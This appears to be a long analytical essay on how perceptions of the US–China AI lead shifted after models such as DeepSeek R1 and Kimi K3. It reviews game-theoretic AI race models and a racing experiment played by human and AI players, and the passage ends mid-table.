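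On general scores, though, R1 was close to the best released models. It trailed o1 by only five points on Arena in February, and on Epoch AI's later scores it was about one month behind the frontier at release. Even Stanford HAI describes the Arena result inconsistently, writing in one place that R1 trailed the top American model, in another that R1 matched it, and in a third that DeepSeek surpassed it. People had good grounds for thinking R1 was nearly as good, but those who expected the gap to keep closing were mistaken, because China's lag grew again over the next year.

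The fall in share prices is weak evidence about the perceived lead. Nvidia sells chips to whoever is ahead, and investors with no view on China could have sold its shares because AI seemed to be getting cheaper. Cheaper AI might equally have raised demand for chips, since running R1 requires them. thezvi raises the possibility that much of the selling was insider trading ahead of policy announcements by President Trump. We can't separate these explanations using the size of the fall alone.

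### Kimi K3, July 2026

Eighteen months later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 set off a similar reaction. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026 and acknowledged that it still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. On the same day, K3 took first place on Arena's leaderboard for front-end coding, which covers the visible parts of websites and apps. Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models* reports ratings of 1,679 for K3, 1,631 for Fable 5 and 1,618 for GPT-5.6 Sol. K3's 48-point lead over Fable 5 means that users would prefer its work about 57% of the time. K3 also came third on the Artificial Analysis index.

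That evening, Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, reported Moonshot's claim that K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described China as appearing to be "rapidly erasing" the American lead. A follow-up, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*, dropped the hedge and opened by calling the lead "gone". It cited the front-end ranking, a price 40% below that of Opus 4.8 and a place just above Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking. Yet its second sentence implied that a lag remained, since it said K3 had caught up with models that were at the frontier "just weeks ago".

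Google's shares fell 4.4% that Thursday, SpaceX's fell 3.1% and Nvidia's fell more than 2%, according to thezvi, and technology shares fell again on Friday. The order of these falls is consistent with K3 hurting weaker American labs most, because Google and SpaceX's AI business both trailed K3 on the ECI and Nvidia does not compete with Moonshot. But three share prices over one day are very little evidence, and other news could have moved any of them. In *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, Ji and Pedone also took the front-end ranking as a hint that the gap was closing faster than expected.

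The most cautious assessments of K3 came last. On launch day, people had the Arena ranking and Moonshot's own benchmark results. The UK AISI and CAISI report on K3's weaker hacking skills came out a week later, and Epoch AI had no official score yet. Someone who formed an opinion in the first two days would have seen mainly the tests on which K3 did best.

New American models soon pushed K3 down the rankings. Arena added Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to its main leaderboards on 27 July, eleven days after K3's launch. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra followed in early September. By mid-September, K3 was ninth on the Artificial Analysis index. ABC News reported the drop in an article headlined "China closes the technology gap with the US", in which Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile".

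The perceived lead can also recover, as Huxiu's December headline about a widening gap suggests. But October's "record-low" 3% figure came out a month after Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, so two strong American releases did not end talk of a vanishing lead.

### The sceptics' account

thezvi sees the same sequence each time: a Chinese lab releases a model, someone cites an impressive benchmark, and people announce that America's lead is over. He lists ten possible repeats of the "DeepSeek moment" between R1 and Kimi K3, or about one every eight weeks. Nine involved Chinese products. The tenth was OpenAI's GPT-5, which disappointed people and so lowered the perceived lead without any Chinese release.

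One of the ten was Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT-5 outperformed by a Chinese startup model* reported that the model beat leading American models on two benchmarks and had cost just $4.6 million to train, and that analysts were calling it another DeepSeek moment. CAISI later tested the model and found it well behind GPT-5 at hacking.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, answered the Axios headline with "No it didn't", though he called K3 "undoubtedly impressive". Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, thought K3 was about as good as he would have expected a Chinese model to be by then, but predicted people would treat it as a DeepSeek moment anyway. He also complained that many were judging K3 on Elo ratings and nearly saturated benchmarks instead of very hard problems. The Arena example above has the same weakness.

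thezvi goes further and argues that many people want such moments, either to promote open models or to argue against regulation and safety precautions. Some surely do. But a motive for making a claim doesn't make it false, and people who favour more caution have an equal motive to believe that the lead is safe. The scores are better evidence than either side's hopes.

### What the alarm got right

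K3 arrived earlier than some well-informed people expected. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei had not expected a Chinese model to approach the best American ones for at least another six months, and that Elon Musk had suggested the first quarter of 2027. "Approach" is vague enough that both might still argue they were right. The sceptics' best point is that K3 was on the existing trend, but that does not justify having expected slower progress than the trend.

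The sceptics also agree that the gap had narrowed. In July, thezvi wrote that the best estimate of the gap in months was the lowest it had been, though he doubted that the gap had shrunk in product generations. UK AISI's December results for K3.1 Pro showed that K3's weakness at hacking had not lasted, so the July report was not proof that Chinese models would stay safely behind.

For many customers, the exact gap hardly matters. Axios pointed out that a cheaper model near the frontier can threaten American companies' prices without being the best. China Daily reported that by October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, at about 85 trillion tokens in 30 days. OpenRouter is a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Heavy use shows that developers found the model good value, but it is poor evidence about the gap at the frontier, because people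 often choose a small, cheap model for routine work.

So the alarm was justified as a warning about competition and how soon dangerous capabilities would spread, but nearly every broad measure available at the time still showed a lead.

### Stated beliefs about the lead

Headlines show what readers saw, which may differ from what they came to believe. A handful of explicit estimates of the lead provide more direct evidence. The table compares them with the lag on Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, which nobody had when the estimates were made.

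| Source of the estimate | Period | Estimated lag | Lag on Epoch AI's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Yaqin, Tsinghua University | Before R1 | 2–3 years | 3.6 months (1 January 2025) |
| Zhang Yaqin | After R1 | 2–3 months | About 1 month at R1's release |
| Artificial Analysis | Second quarter of 2025 | Under 3 months | 3.0 months (1 July 2025) |
| US AI leaders and policymakers, according to Axios | Before Kimi K3 | 6–12 months | 6.6 months (1 July 2026) |
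| Ryan Fedasiuk, American Enterprise Institute | After Kimi K3 | "a matter of weeks" | 4.4 months at K3's release |
| thezvi | After Kimi K3 | At least 4 months, probably 6 | 4.4 months at K3's release |

Before R1, Zhang's estimate was far too long, since the longest lag Epoch AI has measured was fourteen months. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) also put the earlier lead at more than a year. For anyone who shared those views, R1 was a useful correction, even if some people overreacted. Before K3, by contrast, the common estimate of six to twelve months was about right, if slightly too long, and the people who switched to "weeks" moved further from Epoch AI's figure.

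A measurement did support Fedasiuk's view. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports his view alongside K3's ranking on the Artificial Analysis index, and scaling01 had used that index to put the lag at five to seven weeks. Much of the disagreement about the perceived lead is therefore about which index to trust.

These estimates are weak evidence of what governments or the public believe. Zhang gave his figure for the period before R1 in hindsight, and Axios summarised a group's views without naming anyone. Each row comes from a different kind of person, so differences between rows may only reflect who was speaking. A better test would be to ask the same officials and AI researchers to estimate the lag in months, and to repeat the question at regular intervals, including just after both Chinese and American releases. This would show whether the perceived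 lag shrinks after every strong Chinese model and grows again when American labs pull ahead.

thezvi compares the story that China has caught up to the "missile gap" of the Cold War. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many American politicians and officials feared that it would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on that fear in 1960. In September 1961, a US National Intelligence Estimate, numbered 11-8/1-61, put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers able to hit the United States, which had more of its own. Kennedy had already sped up the Polaris and Minuteman missile programmes that March, a month after his defence secretary told reporters that there was no gap. The United States needed spy satellites to count Soviet missiles, and the false estimate lasted for years. Anyone can test a Chinese model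 within days of its release, so a false belief about AI should be much easier to correct, provided that people look again after the first headlines.

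## What theory predicts when a gap narrows

A belief that a rival has caught up can affect safety only if labs act on it. Economists and political scientists use race models to study how labs might act. In these models, each competitor chooses how fast and how carefully to work while anticipating what its rivals will do. In the best-known model, the leader's safety is proportional to its lead, so it falls as the gap narrows, but in others a follower that catches up can make the race safer.

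### Safety as the gap divided by enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of AI-building capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

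Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins safely, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams can see each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e). The follower has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

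s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), which is the same as s ≤ Δ / e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety level to the gap divided by the enmity (Δ / e), or to 1 if the gap is larger than the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

| Enmity | Gap | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
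| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 70% |

In the second row, the leader has a safety of 0.6. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, for a payoff of 0.3. Letting the leader win gives the follower the same payoff, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

The model doesn't measure time, but its units can be converted to months. If full precautions would delay any team by ten months, a gap of 0.3 is a three-month lead. At full enmity, the leader spends exactly three months on precautions. At an enmity of 0.5, it can spend six, because the follower would rather lose to a fairly careful leader than win by being reckless.

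The cap means some narrowing is harmless. At an enmity of 0.5, shrinking the gap from 0.9 to 0.6 does not change the chance of disaster, while shrinking it from 0.3 to 0.1 doubles it. A leader that underestimates its lead can create the same danger. If it is ahead by 0.3 but believes it is ahead by 0.1, it will choose a safety of 0.2 when it could have won with 0.6. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider such mistakes, but their formula suggests that the perceived lead matters as much as the measured one.

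### Why knowing a rival's strength can add danger

The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* warns that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. The paper draws each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters compared with the time a team saves by skipping precautions. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

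| Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, but stays careful if it is strong because it expects to win anyway. A disaster is then likely only when both teams are weak. If the teams know each other's capability, a disaster is likely whenever they are close, even if both are strong. A strong team that learns its rival is level is therefore less cautious than it would otherwise have been.

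The last row is an exception to the abstract's warning. When there is less enmity and precautions slow teams down a lot, teams that know both capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own, because a leader that sees its rival is weak has less reason to skip precautions.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that the exception is closer to the general rule. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, using the same kind of curve that Arena uses for votes:

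chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × (A's score − B's score)))

The number m is the race's decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1, A wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 10, and almost always if m is 100. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because the same small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more.

When capabilities are revealed, teams that discover they are close cut safety drastically, and teams that discover they are far apart compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so openness about capabilities usually lowers the risk. They also recall that fear of a German atomic bomb drove the American project. Albert Einstein said afterwards that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Better information about the gap between the two projects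 would have removed a reason to hurry.

### Patent races and desperate followers

Economists modelled patent races decades earlier. In a 1987 model by Christopher Harris and John Vickers, two firms work through a series of steps towards a prize, and each can see how far the other has got. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes. A firm that is far behind has little to gain from extra effort, so it eases off, and then the leader can too.

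In a patent race, the extra effort mostly costs the firms money. In AI, it could also take time and computing power away from safety, which would make a close race more dangerous. This last point goes beyond the patent models, which include neither a shared disaster nor a choice about safety.

Narrowing a gap can reduce risk if the follower is desperate. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can either gamble by deploying a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A follower that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, doesn't gamble unless it catches up, so narrowing the gap adds risk. But a capable and very hostile follower that is slightly behind has its best chance of winning if it gambles. If it catches up, it can win without gambling, and the shared risk falls.

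Armstrong and colleagues miss this case because in their model the leader always wins, so the follower's recklessness never does harm. The case also fits the finding stated in the title of an experiment with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

### More contenders at the frontier

When a follower catches up, more labs have a real chance of being first. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of competing firms affects a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Each firm in the model divides its resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts more into speed, and the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe rises.

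The simplest case in *Racing to the Precipice*, where nobody knows anyone's capability, has a similar result. A slight cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many teams there are. It also raises the risk of disaster if that team wins, but the team wins only half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own choice, safety equals the maximum capability divided by (enmity × number of teams). If the maximum capability and the enmity are both 1, two teams choose a safety of 0.5 and five choose 0.2.

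Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the authors' policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate". Giving each firm more resources makes the outcome safer as well as faster when the number of firms is below that threshold, but adds danger when it is above.

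In September 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI were at the frontier on the ECI, with six other developers close together some distance behind. If those six caught up, the number of contenders would rise from two to eight. By this argument, that increase would matter more than a change in the gap between the top two.

### Two firms under a shared risk of disaster

In the models so far, apart from the patent race and *Safety Not Guaranteed*, each competitor chooses once and cannot react. Real labs watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a full stop to top speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction, g, of top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once it goes beyond that, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster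 that would end their profits.

The firms can race at top speed or pace themselves to match safety knowledge. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability grows and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's does. Racing is faster than pacing by 1 − g, so if both race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both pace. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up more, (1 − g)α. These two numbers divide the possible outcomes:

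| Disaster risk while racing | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | They race, and lasting restraint is impossible |
| Between the two | They may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 − g)α | They can pace, and racing regardless of the rival no longer pays |

One of the paper's examples sets α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, which puts the two thresholds at 0.5 and 1. The disaster risk of 0.9 falls between them, so both outcomes are possible, though both firms would be better off pacing. If a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will race no matter what, it earns 0.345 by racing and 0.340 by slowing down until the rival draws level. A change in what the firm expects its rival to do can therefore lead it to race, even when the disaster risk stays the same.

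Here, a narrowing gap can be part of the safe path. In the cooperative outcome, the leader holds back until the follower catches up, and then both advance at the same pace as safety knowledge. The leader will wait only if safety knowledge is not too far behind, because otherwise it would give up too much growth while still exposed to disaster.

Hidden capability makes this harder. If a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, it can race secretly during the delay before deployment and build a lead of (1 − g) times that delay before its rival responds. With g at 0.5, a fifteen-week delay, like the one before the public got a model of Mythos Preview's class, would put a cheating firm seven and a half weeks ahead. At intermediate risk, firms can sustain restraint only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside labs to shorten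 it.

This is compatible with the warning in *Racing to the Precipice* that more information about rivals can increase the danger, because the teams in that paper's model can't respond to what they see. Firms that can respond have a reason to slow down when they see a rival slow down, and a reason not to cheat if they know the rival would notice.

### Stopping, trust and the size of the racing effect

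*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, assumes that a firm that stops cannot restart. In its model, two firms that see each other's decisions instantly never go past the point at which either would stop if it believed its rival's technology was frozen. They may stop sooner, but no sooner than a monopolist would. The paper also assumes that a rival's progress never reduces, and may increase, the reward for getting further ahead. A leader with a close rival may therefore go further before stopping than one with a distant rival, which supports the usual worry about narrow gaps.

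Trust also matters. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, both race until disaster, even when each would gladly stop if the other did. At middling levels of trust, faster detection tempts each firm to wait until it sees the other stop, which can destroy an early halt that would otherwise hold. Once detection is fast enough, stopping becomes stable again.

Lab leaders have described much the same problem. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce a pause.

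None of this shows how large the effect of racing is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates it for three equal labs that divide their computing power between research, safety and customers. In its model, the race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs take 18 months to get there. Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

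The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the labs' desire to be first at whatever strength would make them race that fast. The result therefore estimates how much labs would slow down under a common rule if they were racing that hard, but it isn't evidence of whether they are. When the race takes less than about 13 months, no strength of desire reproduces the assumed behaviour.

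Labs hurry because each wants the prize for coming first, and because each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. By Gan's averaged estimate, the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing on safety, up from 5%, would lower the risk only to 54%, because each lab would still gain from speed.

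### When a narrower gap does not reduce safety

A leader has less reason to cut corners if it bears enough of the harm. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the payoffs in *Racing to the Precipice* assume a disaster hurts every firm equally. Suppose the team responsible also has to pay compensation, so that its payoff is −0.5 and its rival's is 0. With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, the earlier calculation then gives the leader a safety of 0.65 instead of 0.2. To win, the follower would have to cut its safety to 0.55, and its expected payoff would be 0.55 − 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.325. Letting the leader win gives it the same payoff, 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.325. Liability raises the leader's safety because it makes a reckless challenge less attractive to the follower.

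Real liability is weaker than this for the worst harms, because a firm can't pay for damage greater than its assets and may expect the government to rescue it (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Trout works for an AI insurance company, which would gain if labs had to buy insurance, but the limit on what a bankrupt firm can pay is not in dispute.

Safety can also help a lab win. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) note that a race to the bottom can occur only if safety work adds less to development speed than the alternatives would. If careful testing makes a product more reliable and customers pay for reliability, a close rival gives a lab reason to test more. This incentive is strongest when customers themselves suffer from failures. Trout argues that markets reward care much less when the victims are outsiders.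 A company choosing a coding assistant will notice if it deletes files, but has little reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help someone else build a weapon.

Parity can make agreement easier, as in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, if each side can see what the other is doing. Gan's model includes a more extreme form of parity, in which every lab publishes its research findings immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, so there would be no prize for speed, and each lab would bear the full danger of its own research. The labs would slow to the pace of the common rule without any agreement. Gan notes that real open releases come late and leave some research private, so they fall short of this. A follower that has drawn level only by working frantically does not remove the prize in this way.

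### Does a large lead buy time?

The strongest argument for wanting a large lead, captured in the formula Δ / e, is that a leader can use its lead to take precautions and still win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* that a healthy American lead would give the United States room to slow down at the most dangerous moment. The timing matters because safety researchers may learn most from the strongest models. Gan's calibration puts three quarters of the danger in the last three of the 18 months. If that is roughly right, even a lead of a few months would be valuable, as long as the leader kept it until then and used it for precautions.

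Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against Racing to AGI*, reconstruct the broader case for racing before attacking it. AGI is possible soon, whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, a country's security depends on who that is, and rivals are racing or soon will be. They represent the supposed choice with these payoffs, A's first:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
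| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gains by racing whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing also endangers the winner, through loss of control over AI, preventive war and other catastrophes. Suppose these dangers reduce the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 2.5. If B holds back, A now does best by holding back too. Racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, so each side's best choice now depends on what it expects the other to do. A LessWrong post from August 2026, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, also disputes this framing and lets readers enter their own probability of doom.

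Trying to gain a lead may also provoke a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence and that an American sprint could change that. In Armstrong's formula, if a country doubles its gap from 0.1 to 0.2 but its efforts also double enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety stays at 0.2.

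The effect of a lead also depends on how the leader gets it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the danger depends on how far the frontier is ahead of safety knowledge. If the leader gains its lead by pushing the frontier forward, it adds to the danger and must use some of the time it has gained to bring the danger back to its earlier level. Holding the follower back avoids this problem, though it may still increase enmity.

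Defenders of racing can answer that some rivals will race whatever anyone else does, so holding back would let those rivals shape the future. That follows if the premise is true, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum largely concede the point for an opponent that is certain to race. But they think such certainty is implausible and that deterrence or cooperation could influence a rival's choice. The argument for a large lead is therefore much stronger for a country that already has one than for a country deciding whether to race for one.

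### Which assumptions fit AI labs

Most of these theoretical models have a finish line, but the AI industry of 2026 has no obvious one. Labs release new AI systems every few months, the lead changes hands, and companies that fall behind keep selling. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not by itself make the United States supreme, because the outcome depends on the size of the gap. It also gives the opposing argument that a small lead could grow rapidly once one side automates AI research. The winner-takes-all models may therefore describe a later stage of AI development better than they describe today's competition for customers.

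Today's competition is also not very decisive, since many customers choose cheaper models that trail the leaders. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, those are the conditions in which accurate public information about the gap lowers the risk. But the information would have to reflect the labs' real capabilities, and outsiders mostly see released models.

The assumption that safety work slows a lab down fits better, since testing delays releases. The assumption of equal harm fits only some dangers. Losing control of a very powerful AI could ruin every lab, while a hacking incident might mainly hurt the victims and the lab whose model was responsible.

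These theoretical models also mostly leave out copying. If a follower relies on distillation, a leader that withholds an AI model also slows the follower, so it loses less of its lead by being cautious than the theoretical models imply. This effect is weaker between Anthropic and OpenAI if each relies mainly on its own research.

How much a given gap matters depends on enmity, meaning how much each side would mind the other winning, and nobody has measured it. It is probably different between two American companies than between two governments. It probably also varies within a company, since investors may fear losing to a rival more than safety researchers do. If Anthropic's leaders would be fairly content to see OpenAI succeed safely, a narrow gap between the two companies need not be very dangerous, but the same gap between the United States and China could be far more dangerous.

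## What experiments on racing behaviour find

The race models disagree about which competitor becomes reckless when a gap changes. Researchers could test them by randomly varying the size of players' head starts and recording how carefully each side plays. There are few experiments on AI races, and none of those described here did this. The closest is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, from July 2026, in which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid people online to play as rival technology companies.

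### The rules of the race

In each round, two players choose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moves a player's company forward one step, and Unsafe moves it one and a half. Unsafe also earns more points immediately, 2.4 if the rival plays Safe and 2 if the rival plays Unsafe, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. From round five, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, or the two companies split the prize if they tie.

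Only a company that wins or ties for first can suffer a setback, which wipes out all its earnings. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the company played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk. Suppose company A plays Unsafe six times in a nine-round race and company B three times. A finishes on 12 steps and B on 10.5, so A wins. If the maximum risk is 60%, A has a 40% chance of losing everything, while B is certain to keep its small earnings.

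Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups. Players could see both companies' progress, earnings, accumulated risk and previous moves. The table gives the average earnings of players who make the same choice every round, and how often the real players chose Unsafe after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Unsafe choices observed |
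|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 56% |

### How people played

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people with an average age of 28.5.

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but players were not. At 90%, two companies that always played Unsafe would expect 7 points each, yet players chose Unsafe more than half the time. The 10% group did take more risk, by about a third of a standard deviation, but the researchers added that group later, and about 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. People's choices between coin-flip gambles in a separate task did not predict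 who would play Unsafe.

The researchers' predictions were not supported, so they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players copied each other. In one of their simpler regressions, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time. Players who opened with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

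Some of the copying may have occurred because certain pairs were aggressive throughout. The effect is weaker in a regression that gives each pair its own baseline. For players who had just played Safe, a rival's Unsafe move raises a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to 65% in the fullest of the main regressions, but only to 57% in this one, where the effect narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057).

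### The evidence on falling behind

The finding in the paper's title is less well supported than the finding on copying. These figures, calculated from the fullest main regression, show that the effect of race position depends on what happened in the previous round.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each extra step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | 26% lower |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 7% lower |
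| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 19% higher |
| Both played Unsafe | 23% higher |

Players who had just played Safe took more risk when they were behind, most clearly when the rival had also played Safe (p = 0.048). After an Unsafe move the pattern reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to play Unsafe again. Most decisions followed a round with at least one Unsafe choice, so the pattern in the paper's title describes only a minority of decisions. A regression that assumes position always has the same effect shows no sign that players who are behind take more risk and, if anything, points slightly the other way.

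That could still understate the effect of falling behind. Both companies advance at least one step every round, so a player can get ahead only by playing Unsafe more often than the rival. The leaders therefore include many people who were inclined to take risks anyway, which may hide some of the caution that a lead would otherwise produce. Assigning head starts at random would remove this problem.

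A later analysis of the same data also found that position plays a small role. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice. The rival's last move supplied 48% of the model's predictive weight and the gap 14%. The model scored only 54% on a measure where guessing would score 50%. Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote this paper, so it is not an independent check.

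### The evolutionary model

To explain the copying, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model of a population whose members each follow one of four strategies:

- Always Safe.
- Always Unsafe.
- Conditionally Safe, which starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move.

The model first calculates what each strategy earns against each of the others. Members then compare their earnings and tend to adopt the more successful strategy:

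chance of switching = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × the other strategy's advantage in points))

The number β sets how strongly earnings affect whether a member switches strategy. If the alternative earns 50 points more, a member is almost certain to switch when β is 2 and has a 62% chance of switching when β is 0.01. Members also occasionally pick a strategy at random.

When earnings matter a lot, the dominant strategy is Always Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60% and Conditionally Safe at 90%. Always Safe never survives because it is too easy to exploit. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, a rival that plays Unsafe once and then Safe beats an Always Safe player by half a step. The rival's risk of a setback is under 7% and its expected score is 103 points, compared with 59 each if both players always played Safe.

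At 90%, the loser can earn more points on average than the winner. A Conditionally Safe player facing one who is always Unsafe plays Safe once, falls half a step behind and stays there. Over nine rounds, the Conditionally Safe player earns 16.6 points with no risk of a setback, while the winner earns 11.8 on average.

These predictions don't match what people did. Pham and colleagues report that the model predicts Unsafe choices 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three risk levels, whereas people chose Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han got a better fit by setting β to 0.01 and letting members pick at random 5% of the time. But a population divided equally among the four strategies would play Unsafe half the time, so a model with this much noise will come fairly close to the human figures. The model shows how copying could persist, but it has no rule based on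 race position, so it has little bearing on whether followers take more risk because they are behind.

### Reckless leaders and reckless followers

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader cuts safety as its lead shrinks. This is compatible with the experiment's result, which seems to put the blame on the follower instead. In this regression the two findings are the same, because one company's lead is the other's deficit and a single coefficient measures how risk-taking changes with both.

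Two players who have just played Safe might each have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe if they were level. With a one-step gap, the regression would then put the leader's chance at 43% and the follower's at 57%. If the gap closes, the leader takes more risk, as Armstrong and colleagues predict, and the follower takes less. The average for the pair stays at 50%. The researchers would have to estimate the two effects separately to learn whether leaders or followers react more strongly.

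Whether closing the gap makes a real race safer would then depend on whose recklessness causes the harm. In Armstrong and colleagues' model it is only the leader's, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed* it can be that of a desperate follower.

The rules of the experiment also encourage players who are behind to take risks. A company that takes risks and still loses the race faces no penalty for them, so players who expect to lose have the least reason to avoid Unsafe. But an AI lab in second place can be sued or lose customers over an accident even if it never takes the lead.

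### AI agents as players

Pham and colleagues also had AI models play the race, and the models differed far more from one another than the human groups did. Over the first five rounds of two-player races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, and the three Gemini models between 73% and 83%, compared with an average of 56% for people.

In races with three to five players, the effect of position depended on the personality that the researchers assigned. These are GPT-5-nano's rates of Unsafe choices, where "in the lead" includes ties:

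| Assigned attitude to risk | In the lead | In the middle | In last place |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% | 33% |
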